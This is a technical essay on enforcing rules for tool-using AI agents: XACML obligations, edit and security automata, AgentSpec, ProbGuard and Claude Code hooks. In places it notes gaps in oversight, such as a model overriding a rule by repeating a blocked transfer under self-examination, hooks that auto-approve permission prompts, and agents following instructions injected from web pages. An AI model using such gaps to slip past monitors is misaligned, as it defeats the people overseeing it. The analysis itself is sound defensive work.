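Rissanen's more practical objection was that policy authors would have to repeat parts of their access policies. In his printing example, the Authority receives the decision that Alice may print, but not the rule that allowed it. Its invoice rule would therefore have to repeat the conditions about staff and authentication to avoid sending her an invoice. If someone later changed the access policy but not the copy, the wrong people would get invoices.

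The Authority only partly fixes the lost approval. If the approval rule fails and no other rule in the Authority applies, the result is Indeterminate, and a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the update. But if the logging rule also applies, deny-overrides again returns Permit with only the logging obligation.

### Conditions on the obligations themselves

Rissanen preferred to let each obligation have its own condition, and Legg agreed that this was probably better on balance. A policy author could then attach both obligations to the outer policy without any dummy Permit rules, using the condition "the action is create, update or destroy" for one and "the document is sensitive" for the other.

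The standard was slow to change how it treats obligations. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) added one algorithm, which evaluates a second policy only if a first one permits, and left the treatment of obligations as it was. The draft of XACML 4.0 replaces obligations and advice with notices, which can have conditions. It also makes the field that ties a notice to Permit or Deny optional, so a single notice can be used to log both decisions.

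The draft also handles errors more safely. If the decision point can't evaluate a notice's condition, the whole rule or policy that contains the notice becomes Indeterminate. With the approval notice on the outermost policy, a failed sensitivity lookup would therefore cause a deny-biased enforcement point to block Bob's update. For this to work, the policy author must mark the sensitivity label as required. Legg's sample policy from 2013 marks it as optional, so a missing label counts as "not sensitive" and the approval step is skipped without an error.

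The draft still stops early, and it repeats the warning about determinism. Notices on individual rules remain as unpredictable as in the four-rule example.

### Combining obligations as sets

Policies in PTaCL, a formal language for access control, return both a decision and a set of obligations, and its operators act on both together. There are three basic operators for decisions. Negation swaps allow and deny, and deny-by-default turns "not applicable" into deny. Both leave the obligations unchanged. Conjunction denies if either part denies, allows only if both parts allow, and keeps the obligations of each part whose decision matches the combined one.

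Other combining algorithms can be built from these three, so the treatment of obligations comes with them. For deny-overrides, it works out as follows:

```text
If any part denies:      (Deny, obligations of all parts that deny)
Else if any permits:     (Permit, obligations of all parts that permit)
Otherwise:               (NotApplicable, no obligations)
```

In the four-rule example, (Deny, {O1d}) and (Deny, {O2d}) combine to (Deny, {O1d, O2d}), so the security team and the privacy officer both hear about the email. Adding the two Permit rules doesn't change the result. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because the union of two sets is the same in either order. In Rissanen's printing example, Alice is still not invoiced when she uses basic authentication, because the policy containing the invoice obligation returns Deny.

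PTaCL also keeps track of what an error might have hidden. Suppose R3p permits the email with `record-disclosure`, neither Deny rule applies, and the decision point can't tell whether R4p applies. PTaCL returns two possible results:

- (Permit, {record-disclosure})
- (Permit, {record-disclosure, ask-approval})

XACML's deny-overrides would return only the first. An enforcement point that receives both could ask for approval as the safer option, but PTaCL does not specify how it should choose.

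A union does not check whether obligations conflict, so it can return both an obligation to mask a phone number and an obligation to log the full email. *An obligation model bridging access control policies and privacy policies* (Ni, Bertino and Lobo, 2008) addresses a related problem. It covers obligations due before or after an action, as well as conditional and repeating ones, and includes algorithms for detecting undesired interactions between obligations and permissions. Checks of this kind would complement PTaCL's unions, since collecting every obligation makes conflicts more likely.

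### What it costs to collect everything

An ordered algorithm is deterministic and can still stop at the first Deny. Collecting every relevant obligation takes more work, because the decision point has to evaluate every applicable policy even after the decision is settled. If ten rules would deny an email and each needs a directory lookup, collecting all their obligations takes ten lookups instead of one.

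Under deny-overrides, the extra work is needed only for denials. The decision point can't permit a call until it has checked every rule for a Deny, so by then it has already found all the permit obligations at that level. This suits agents because approval, redaction and most logging are obligations attached to a Permit. Under permit-overrides, the extra work is needed for permitted calls instead, which are likely to be the majority for a useful agent.

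An inner policy that uses permit-overrides can stop at its first Permit and drop an `ask-approval` obligation before the outer deny-overrides can collect it. A policy author who needs the obligation to survive should therefore check the combining algorithm at every level or attach the obligation to the outermost policy.

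## Edit automata: what halting, blocking and rewriting can each enforce

XACML's combining algorithms decide one request at a time, but many rules for agents apply to a whole run, such as "no email after reading the customer database" or "every payment must be logged before the agent finishes". Whether a system can guarantee such a rule depends on what its enforcement point can do to a call. Computer scientists were studying this question long before AI agents existed. They treat the decision point and the enforcement point as a single *monitor*, which intercepts each of a program's actions (here, an agent's tool calls) before it takes effect.

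### What halting can guarantee

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that can only respond by terminating the program. He modelled them as *security automata*, which are state machines that read each action and move to a new state. If the current state has no transition for an action, the monitor terminates the program. One of his examples has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second has no transition for sending a message, so if a program tries to send one after reading a file, the monitor terminates it before the message is sent.

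Such a monitor sees only one run and can't see its future. If the run so far breaks the policy, the monitor must halt it at once, even if a later action would have put things right, because the program might stop before it gets there. Halting can therefore enforce only policies whose violations are permanent. These are called *safety properties*, and the informal definition is that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, P is a safety property if the following holds for every run σ:

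```text
If σ violates P, then σ has a finite beginning σ'
such that every run that begins with σ' violates P.
```

"No email after reading the database" is a safety property because nothing the agent does later can undo a violation. "Every payment is eventually logged" is not a safety property, because the agent can always add a missing entry later.

Some policies compare several possible runs. For example, whether an email leaks the database depends on whether the email would have been different if the data had been different. Schneider pointed out that monitors can only enforce something stricter than such a policy. A ban on all email after a database read prevents the leak, but it also stops harmless emails.

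Halting a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program stops. A rule that an agent must answer each customer within an hour has the same problem.

Schneider also considered notifying the program of a violation and letting it try another step, much as a denial does. Adding this option to halting doesn't let a monitor enforce more policies, and a monitor that could *only* notify would enforce fewer. For example, if an agent has ten steps to release a lock, every refused attempt uses up a step, and eventually the monitor has to end the run. Arguments for denying rather than halting, such as those based on Anthropic's figures on false blocks, are therefore about usefulness, not stronger guarantees.

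### Four kinds of monitor

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated a monitor as an editor that turns the sequence of actions a program attempts into the sequence that actually runs. They set two requirements:

- *Soundness*: every sequence that comes out obeys the policy.
- *Transparency*: if the attempted sequence already obeys the policy, the monitor preserves its meaning.

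Soundness alone is cheap. A monitor that blocks everything is sound for any policy that an idle agent satisfies.

For each attempted action `a`, a monitor has up to four possible transitions:

```text
Accept:    run a, then read the next action
Halt:      drop a and everything after it
Suppress:  drop a, then read the next action
Insert:    run some other actions, then look at a again
```

| Automaton | Accept | Halt | Suppress | Insert | Closest outcomes for an agent |
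|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Allow, halt |
| Suppression | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allow, halt, deny |
| Insertion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Allow, halt, allow with an obligation |
| Edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All of these, plus rewrite and defer |

XACML's `record-disclosure` obligation is an insertion if the enforcement point writes to the register before it sends the email. Claude Code and some agent control standards offer rewrites, which combine an insertion with a suppression because the monitor runs the changed call and drops the original.

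How much the extra powers add depends on how strictly transparency is defined. Under *precise* enforcement, the monitor must let each action of a valid run through before it processes the next one. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, all four automata then enforce the same policies, the safety properties. To enforce any other policy, a monitor would have to alter a sequence that a later action could have made valid, and it could then no longer reproduce that valid run step by step.

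*Effective* enforcement only requires the output to be equivalent to a valid input, and what counts as equivalent depends on the system. Closing a file twice may count as the same as closing it once. Under this definition, suppression and insertion automata can each enforce a policy that the other cannot. A suppression automaton can drop an unauthenticated login, because if an authenticated one follows, the first was unnecessary. An insertion automaton can make a cable-car passenger show a ticket on boarding, because showing it twice does no harm.

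An edit automaton can effectively enforce any property, as long as every run ends and the monitor can compute whether a finite sequence obeys the policy. It holds back actions until the whole sequence so far obeys the policy, then releases them.

### One policy, four monitors

One example is the rule "every payment must be logged before the agent finishes". Here, `pay(1)` is the first payment and `log(1)` is its log entry.

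If "finishes" means that the agent calls a tool named `finish`, this rule is a safety property, violated by calling `finish` while a payment is unlogged. A truncation automaton can prevent the violation by ending the run just before that call. This satisfies the rule as written, but the payment has gone out and nobody will log it. Schneider found the same gap in a rule for sellers. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else between taking a customer's money and delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver. Denying the call to `finish` instead, with a message about the missing log entry, gives the agent a chance to write it.

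The rule's author probably wants the stronger guarantee that no run ends with an unlogged payment, even if the agent crashes. Under this reading, `pay(1)` alone is a violation, while `pay(1); log(1)` is fine. A truncation automaton cannot enforce this. If it accepts the first payment, the agent may crash before logging it, and if it halts, it may end a run that was about to log the payment properly. A suppression automaton cannot enforce it either, because if it drops the payment and the agent then logs it, the log describes a payment that nobody made.

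An insertion automaton can enforce the rule if an extra log entry does no harm. When the agent attempts `pay(1)`, the monitor runs `log(1)` and then lets the payment through. It has to log first because it can only insert an action when the agent attempts one, and the agent may not attempt another.

An edit automaton has two ways to do it. Here is what each would run if the agent attempts a payment, an email and a log entry:

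| The agent attempts | A log-first monitor runs | A hold-back monitor runs |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(1)` | `log(1)`, `pay(1)` | Nothing |
| `email` | `email` | Nothing |
| `log(1)` | Nothing, since the entry exists | `pay(1)`, `email`, `log(1)` |

If the agent crashes after attempting the email, the log-first monitor leaves a logged payment, and the hold-back monitor leaves no payment and no email. The hold-back monitor reproduces valid runs exactly, but the log-first monitor reorders the calls, so it is transparent only if the order doesn't matter.

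Holding back can fail for an agent that runs indefinitely. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the theory to infinite runs. They showed that holding back works for *renewal properties*, where an infinite run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to points at which everything so far is valid. Their counterexample involves opening and closing resources, but it carries over to payments that overlap:

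```text
pay(1); pay(2); log(1); pay(3); log(2); pay(4); log(3); ...
```

The agent eventually logs every payment, but at any moment some payment is still unlogged. A monitor that holds payments back until all of them are logged would never release any, while a monitor that logs each payment before releasing it would be able to release them all.

### Monitors that also choose the result

The edit automata model doesn't include tool results. In it, a monitor can always drop an action and wait to see what the program does next. But an agent that looks up an address and then emails it can't attempt the email until the lookup returns something, so a monitor can't drop the lookup and wait to see whether the email follows.

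Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, therefore required every action to return a result before the program continues. The monitors in this model are called *mandatory results automata*. As Ligatti describes them in a set of slides, they sit between an untrusted program and the system that executes its actions. Whenever an action or a result arrives, the monitor responds either with an action for the system or with a result for the program. This covers most of the outcomes in agent rule languages:

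| Outcome | What arrives at the monitor | What the monitor sends |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | A call | The same call to the tool, and later the tool's result to the agent |
| Deny | A call | A refusal to the agent, as the call's result |
| Rewrite | A call | A changed call to the tool |
| Ask | A call, then a person's answer | A question to the person, then either the call to the tool or a refusal to the agent |
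| Redact | A tool's result | A masked result to the agent |

Ligatti gives an example of each of the last two. In one, a program asks for a list of files, the system returns `foo.txt` and `.hidden`, and the monitor passes on only `foo.txt`. In the other, a program tries to shut down the computer, and the monitor opens a confirmation window. The monitor executes the shutdown if the user clicks OK and returns an empty result if the user cancels.

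Results also make the payment rule more reliable. When the agent attempts `pay(1)`, the monitor can send `log(1)` and wait for the result. If the log is unavailable, the monitor returns an error to the agent and does not make the payment. If the entry succeeds, the monitor makes the payment and passes the receipt to the agent. An edit automaton would pay without knowing whether its log entry had succeeded.

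According to Ligatti, mandatory results automata are stronger than truncation automata but weaker than edit automata, because they can't postpone a decision arbitrarily. He considers such postponement unrealistic in most systems. Reddy showed that monitors of this kind can enforce all safety properties and some non-safety policies.

They also make a separate transparency requirement unnecessary. A policy can refer to the monitor's inputs as well as its outputs, so its author can write the required edit into the policy. In the file example, if the system returns the list L, the only valid output is `filter(L)`. A rule that masks phone numbers in a database result could work the same way. One could then prove that the monitor masks every number the filter recognizes, but not that the agent can still do its job without those numbers.

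Editing makes monitors harder to combine. Schneider showed that several halting monitors, run together, enforce all of their policies. Ligatti leaves open whether the same holds for monitors that change actions, and gives an example in which one policy requires the first action to open file `f` and another requires it to open file `f'`. A monitor can enforce either policy alone, but any first action breaks at least one of them.

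### Calls that can't be held back

In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and his colleagues acknowledged that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, watch how the program handles the reply, and then decide to block the email. Delaying an action is also a problem when its effect depends on timing. For example, holding a share order in a buffer for an hour can change its effect.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds this limit into a model of tool-using agents. A gate must allow, block or replace each call before it takes effect, and it must leave every call in a valid run unchanged. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", which an edit automaton can enforce by buffering payments. The gate can't, because a payment is irreversible once it goes through, and blocking it would change a valid run in which the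 confirmation was about to come.

Replacing calls doesn't let the gate enforce more policies, but it can reduce the harm from its mistakes. If a block counts as a loss of 1 to the user and a safe replacement as at most 0.3, then for a gate that wrongly stops 10% of valid calls, replacing those calls instead of blocking them reduces the expected loss from 0.10 to at most 0.03 per valid call. The same analysis applies to human approval only if the approver always returns a safe action, and Ray makes no claim about approvers who make mistakes.

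Like the 2003 result on precise enforcement, this theorem depends on a very strict reading of transparency. That reading rules out the log-first monitor because the monitor adds a call to a run that might have been valid. A company that doesn't mind the extra entry can still enforce its payment rule. The simplest way is probably to give the agent only one payment tool, which writes the log entry before it pays.

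Some systems do hold calls back. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that puts an agent's file changes into a shadow copy and its outgoing messages into an outbox, then checks the whole task before releasing either. On 45 risky workflows the team built, Cordon stopped every violation before release, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14.

The shadow copy works well because the agent can read back its own changes as if they were real. The outbox suits a notification at the end of a task, but not a question whose answer the agent needs to continue. Once a message has been sent, Cordon can only record it and try to compensate for its effects.

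How much a monitor can hold back or repair therefore depends on the tool. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can't remedy. It argues that better models and prompts can't make an action easier to undo, but better tools can, for example if a booking service adds a way to cancel.

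### When an edited run counts as the same run

An engineer can list the sequences that count as equivalent for a file system. It's much harder to say whether an email without the customer's phone number is equivalent to one with it. The two are equivalent if the consultant only needed the sales figures, but not if the consultant was supposed to call the customer. This question arises for every edit tried in Sankar and colleagues' search for permissible edits.

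The theory needs an equivalence relation, which must be transitive, and even a good judge of "close enough" would not supply one. A user who asked for 70 units might accept 65, and one who asked for 65 might accept 60. Transitivity would then make 70 equivalent to 60, and repeating such steps would eventually make it equivalent to ordering nothing.

The theory of edit automata defines transparency by comparing the monitor's output with a given sequence of attempted actions. This definition is hard to apply to language-model agents because they react to refusals and masked results, so after the first edit there is no original run to compare with.

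Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically when no gate is present. When a gate blocks the first call, one agent stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. Logs recorded without the gate are the same for both agents, so a team can't reliably predict what a deny rule will do by replaying it over old logs.

Ray also tested this by running an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the lighter of two gates, the agent avoided 29 attacks that had succeeded without a gate, but fell for 22 that had failed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. With the stricter gate, the agent avoided 34 attacks and fell for 5 new ones. In a larger set of runs, however, the stricter gate intervened on 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

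*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that blocking unsafe actions doesn't by itself lead an agent to complete the task safely. Transparency proofs are feasible for narrow tools, where an engineer can state that a duplicate log entry is harmless. For open-ended tasks, the best available substitute is to run the agent with the rule on and measure how often it still does what the user asked.

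## AgentSpec: four enforcement actions in a rule language for agents

AgentSpec is a rule language for language-model agents. Its rules have four possible outcomes, called enforcement actions: ending the run, asking the user, running a different action, or handing the problem back to the model. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines these actions formally and tests the language on agents that write code, handle household objects and drive cars. The paper appeared at a software engineering conference in April 2026.

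### How a rule works

A rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the actions to enforce. In outline, the grammar is:

```text
Program ::= Rule+
Rule    ::= rule Id
            trigger Event
            check Pred*
            enforce Enforce+
            end
Event   ::= state_change | before_action | agent_finish
          | (an event specific to the domain)
Pred    ::= True | False | !Pred
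          | (a condition specific to the domain)
Enforce ::= stop | user_inspection
          | invoke_action(Params) | llm_self_examine
```

The plus sign means "one or more", the asterisk "any number" and the exclamation mark "not". Each condition is a Python function that returns true or false. The conditions describe the dangerous case, and the rule fires only if all of them are true. The grammar has no "or", so firing on either of two conditions requires two rules or a single Python function that checks both.

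Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, where it intercepts the function that advances the agent by one step. It can evaluate rules before a tool call runs, after the tool returns, and when the agent is about to finish. If no rule fires, the call goes ahead.

Their opening example is a user who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but a new employee could also be called Bob. This rule guards against the mix-up:

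```text
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose the agent picks the employee's account. AgentSpec intercepts the planned transfer, which matches the trigger, and calls `is_to_family_member`. The function returns false, the exclamation mark turns this into true, and the rule fires. AgentSpec then pauses the agent and asks the user whether to proceed. This works only if the function checks the account. If it only looked up the name "Bob", it would find the son, and AgentSpec would let the transfer through.

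### The same transfer under each action

Changing the `enforce` line changes what happens to the transfer and what the model receives next.

With `user_inspection`, the transfer runs unchanged if the user approves it, and the model receives the bank's response as usual. If the user refuses, the formal definition replaces the transfer with the agent's "finish" action, which ends the run. The definition gives the user no way to correct the recipient, so a user who meant the other Bob has to start again.

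With `stop`, AgentSpec makes the same replacement without asking anyone. The transfer can't run, and the model gets no further turn. Because `stop` halts the agent instead of just denying the action, it can enforce only what a truncation automaton can.

With `invoke_action`, AgentSpec runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as saving the payment as a draft. In the formal definition, this action replaces the transfer. The model receives the result and generates its next step, which could be another attempt at the transfer. The grammar doesn't specify what the action's parameters may contain, so it's unclear whether the draft could reuse the amount and recipient from the original call. If it could, the action would amount to a rewrite.

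With `llm_self_examine`, the model receives an observation that its planned transfer violates the rule. It then plans a "corrective action" while still trying to fulfil the user's request. In this example, it might identify the second Bob and choose the son's account, but the definition doesn't prevent it from choosing the employee's account again.

AgentSpec has no plain *deny* and no action for redacting a tool's result. The closest substitute for *deny* is probably an `invoke_action` that only returns a refusal.

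An action's usefulness also depends on the rule's trigger. A rule on `agent_finish` could use `invoke_action` to write a missing log entry before the agent finishes, which would help with the payment-logging policy discussed earlier. Using `stop` there would be useless, since it would replace one finish action with another.

### When several rules fire

AgentSpec has no equivalent of XACML's combining algorithms. Its formal semantics applies every enforcement action of every rule that fires, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which rule comes first or which action takes precedence.

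Rule order could cancel a halt in AgentSpec, whereas in XACML's four-rule example it changed who received an alert but never the decision. Suppose one rule stops any transfer above $10,000, another sends transfers outside the family to self-examination, and the agent tries to send $20,000 to the employee. The run ends if AgentSpec applies `stop` second, but if it applies `stop` first, self-examination then adds a corrective action after the finish action. The definition ends the run only if the *last* action is a finish action, so on a literal reading the agent keeps going.

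The implementation may well avoid this, for example by ending the run as soon as any rule calls `stop`, but the paper doesn't specify such a step and reports no test with conflicting rules.

A rule's enforcement actions form an ordered list. In the paper's example of a longer list, a driving rule sets five parameters, such as the distance to keep from the vehicle in front. These don't interfere with one another, but other combinations would. If a rule lists `user_inspection` before `llm_self_examine`, the user approves one transfer and the model may then replace it with another that nobody has seen. Reversing the order would let the user judge the revised transfer, so a rule that combines the two should list `user_inspection` last.

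### Code execution: asking the user

For the code agent, Wang and colleagues used RedCode-Exec, a dataset of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and wrote one rule per category. The example rule in the paper fires when a program fetches content from a website outside an approved list and prints that content. Its action is `user_inspection`, and the researchers themselves acted as the user.

The agent tried to run code for 422 of the 750 instructions. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The researchers let 58 of the flagged programs through as harmless and blocked the other 275.

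AgentSpec reports preventing over 90% of unsafe executions. This figure seems to leave out two categories in which the agent wrote 58 programs and the rules flagged none. The authors inspected those programs and found that the agent hadn't included the requested bug. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rule flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The 91% is a detection rate rather than a prevention rate, because it includes 58 other programs that the rules flagged but the authors allowed to run.

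We can learn little about human approval from these results. The inspectors were researchers who knew the dataset and analysed each program's behaviour, and an ordinary user trying to finish a task may be much less careful. The researchers also gave the same verdict to every flagged program within a category. They passed all of them in four categories, including all 24 programs that loaded serialized data unsafely, and blocked all of them in the other 18 categories. There was no comparison group of harmless coding tasks, so we don't know how often these rules would interrupt normal work.

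### Household robots: stopping

The second experiment used SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, with 12 rules covering 250 hazardous cases. One instruction is to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. A rule on `pour` checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't on the list, so the rule calls `stop` before the agent pours. This rule covered 96 of the 250 cases.

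Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With AgentSpec, it carried out 0% of them for all ten types, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

The zeros are mainly evidence that the conditions correctly picked out the dangerous steps, because `stop` then prevents those steps however the model behaves. The small loss on safe tasks is more informative, because it shows that fairly simple conditions can separate most safe pours from dangerous ones. Still, the rules were written for these kinds of hazard, and new kinds would need new rules.

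A later test by other researchers supports this. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) used AgentSpec as a baseline against injected instructions in areas such as banking and travel. The rules caught essentially every attack that produced a forbidden call, but rules written for one area caught almost nothing in another, where the tools and lists of approved recipients were different.

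### Driving: corrective actions

The driving tests used Apollo, an autonomous driving system, in eight simulated scenarios that had led to traffic violations or a stuck vehicle. Wang and colleagues took the rules from earlier work on repairing such failures. One rule, for instance, sets new distances for following, yielding, overtaking and stopping when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. With the rules in place, every run complied with the law.

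This is the only one of the three experiments that used corrective actions, and a language model wasn't driving. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control logic, and its motion planner accepts numerical limits directly. The result shows that AgentSpec can express useful corrections for such a planner, but the experiment didn't test how a language model reacts when the system runs something other than the call the model requested.

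### Rules written by a model

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write the rules. For code and household tasks, they included a tenth of the risky cases in the prompt as examples and tested the rules on the rest. The code rules caught 87.26% of the risky cases.

The paper describes its household results inconsistently. The abstract gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that nearly all the flagged cases were risky but that the rules missed 29% of the risky ones. Elsewhere the paper describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which is recall. The abstract's version fits better with the paper's discussion of missed hazards, such as a kettle full of wine on a stove.

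Some of the model's rules were too narrow and others too broad. Its rule on deleting configuration files covered only the files named in its examples, while its rule on pouring banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

In the driving tests, o1 received no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. It also had to decide what the car should do, and it sometimes chose badly. Its collision rule made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the car's distances smoothly. Current models would probably do better, but a team reviewing generated rules should check the action as well as the condition.

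### What the overhead figures leave out

AgentSpec takes 1.42 milliseconds on average to parse the rules. Checking the conditions takes another 2.83 milliseconds for code and 1.11 milliseconds for household tasks. These delays are trivial because the agents' average run times were 25.4 seconds for code and 9.82 seconds for household tasks.

The reported timings cover deciding whether a rule fires, and `stop` adds almost nothing to that. The other three actions add the time it takes for the user to answer, the replacement action to run, or the model to reason again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these delays but don't measure them. When a rule requires an answer from the user, waiting for it will usually be by far the longest delay.

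### Letting the model reconsider

None of the reported experiments tests `llm_self_examine`, the most unusual of the four enforcement actions, and none compares two of the actions on the same tasks.

When a rule calls `stop`, the transfer to the wrong Bob doesn't happen, as long as the condition is correct and AgentSpec intercepts the call. When a rule calls `llm_self_examine`, the outcome also depends on how the model responds. If the model simply confused two people, the warning gives it new information and it will probably correct itself. If it was following instructions hidden in a web page to pay the employee, those instructions may still be in its context while it reconsiders. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that something independent of the agent should enforce its specifications. AgentSpec's self-examination only partly meets this standard, because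 independent code detects the violation but the model decides what to do about it.

If AgentSpec doesn't check the corrective action before running it, the model can override the rule by proposing the same transfer twice. In Wang and colleagues' informal description, the system re-evaluates after each action until no rule is violated. In their formal definition, it plans the corrective action and then runs it, with no check in between. If there is a check, a repeated transfer triggers the rule again, so self-examination becomes a denial with an explanation. It would then need a limit on retries, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode.

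*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that stages each tool call and runs it only after a policy has approved the exact arguments. If the policy rejects the call, the system clears it and tells the model why. The model can then try a different call, but it can't approve that call itself, and the new call has to pass through the same two stages. Soteria halts only when a tool's result contradicts what the tool was supposed to do, for example if a reservation is still active after the tool was called to cancel it.

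The best available evidence on stopping versus reconsidering comes from a later system by the same lead author. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate from recorded runs how likely an agent is to stay safe, and intervene when this probability falls below a threshold. A higher threshold therefore means earlier and more frequent interventions. The system can either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. On household tasks with GPT-4o mini, the results were:

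| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the same threshold, warning the model left over five times as many unsafe outcomes as stopping it, but the agent completed more than four times as many tasks. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, stopping was less safe and completed fewer tasks than warning at 0.9. So if a team can't accept losing most of its completed tasks, a strict monitor that warns may serve it better than a lenient one that stops.

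These figures come from one small model, and the warning is weaker than AgentSpec's self-examination because it leaves the agent free to continue with its original plan. Stopping also seems to disrupt much more of the agent's work here than in the AgentSpec experiment, where safe tasks lost only about four percentage points. The task mixes differ, but the main reason is probably that AgentSpec's rules trigger on a specific dangerous step, while ProbGuard acts on a forecast and interrupts many runs that would have ended safely. `stop` disrupts little useful work when its condition is precise. When the condition is only a guess about what the agent will do next, letting the model reconsider preserves far more of its work but allows some violations that stopping would have prevented.

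## Claude Code: allow, deny, ask, defer and changed input

Claude Code users write rules as hooks. A hook that runs before a tool call can return allow, deny, ask or defer, which suspends the call so that it can be resumed later. The hook can also replace the call's arguments. Unlike AgentSpec, Claude Code has a plain deny and a way to defer, and it ranks the four decisions in a fixed order. That order doesn't cover replaced arguments, which cause most of the difficulties.

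### A silent hook approves nothing

Claude Code can reach a mail server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. If the server is called `mail`, its tool gets the name `mcp__mail__send_email`. Before each call to that tool, Claude Code starts the hook and gives it the tool's name and arguments. Under the format in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the hook can then print a decision:

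```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "ask",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "The recipient is outside the company"
  }
}
```

`PreToolUse` is the event that fires before a tool call. The decision determines what happens to the email and who reads the reason.

| Decision | What happens to the email | Who sees the reason |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | It normally goes out without a permission prompt | Nobody, unless they open the debug log |
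| `deny` | It doesn't go out, and the agent carries on | The model |
| `ask` | It waits for the user | The user, or the model if nobody can answer |
| `defer` | It stays pending while the run ends | Nobody, unless they open the debug log |

A hook can also exit successfully without printing anything. Claude Code treats this as no decision, and the call goes on to the normal permission checks, which may still block it or prompt the user. Suppose a hook checks recipients against a blocklist and prints nothing because the consultant isn't on it. If Claude Code treated the lack of output as approval, this hook would remove the permission prompt for every address not on the blocklist.

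Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, is less precise about this. In these developers' programs, a hook is a callback function rather than a script. The guide tells them to return an empty object "to allow the operation without changes", which sounds like approval. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes the hook step as one that can deny a call or pass it on. A developer who wants to skip the prompt has to return `allow` explicitly.

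A script can block a call without printing JSON by exiting with code 2. Exit code 1, the conventional Unix sign of failure, doesn't block anything by itself. If a script exits with code 1 but prints a valid decision, Claude Code normally follows the decision and ignores the code. Exit code 2 blocks the call even if the script also prints `allow`.

### When hooks and permission rules disagree

If hooks return different decisions, Claude Code uses the one that comes first in this order: `deny`, `defer`, `ask`, `allow`. So if one hook returns `allow` for the email because the agent works for the sales team, and another returns `ask` because the recipient is an outsider, Claude Code prompts the user.

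Claude Code ranks `defer` as stricter than `ask`. This makes sense because it runs the hooks again when it resumes a deferred call, so the hook that returned `ask` can do so again. If `ask` took precedence, the user's answer would settle the call before the other process could check it.

Claude Code starts all matching hooks in parallel and, according to Anthropic, waits for every one to finish before it merges the results, whereas XACML's deny-overrides stops at the first denial. A logging hook therefore records the email even if another hook denies it. This is useful for recording attempts, but the disclosure register would list the consultant as having received an email that Claude Code blocked. A hook that runs after the call should update the register instead.

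Users and administrators can also write static rules in settings files. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names that exact command.

Combining the two sets of rules gives the following results for a normal call:

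| The hook returns | A deny rule matches | An ask rule matches | Only an allow rule matches | No rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blocked | User asked | Runs | The permission mode decides |
| `allow` | Blocked | User asked | Runs | Runs |
| `ask` | Blocked | User asked | User asked | User asked |
| `deny` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A hook can therefore make the static rules stricter but not looser. If an administrator denies a tool, a plugin's hook can't override that. A hook's denial also holds in the mode that otherwise skips permission checks, so a user can't bypass it by changing modes.

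Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that a hook's `ask` didn't override stored permissions. If so, a command that a user had once approved permanently could run without the prompt that the hook requested. Claude Code does prompt the user in this case, which is the `ask` row under "only an allow rule matches" in its table.

In Claude Code, `ask` doesn't guarantee that a person sees the call. A second type of hook runs on the `PermissionRequest` event, when Claude Code is about to show a prompt, and can approve or reject the call on the user's behalf. It can also save a new allow rule so that the prompt doesn't appear again. Anthropic warns that without a narrow filter, such a hook would approve every prompt, including those for shell commands. A company that relies on `ask` therefore needs to check who can install `PermissionRequest` hooks.

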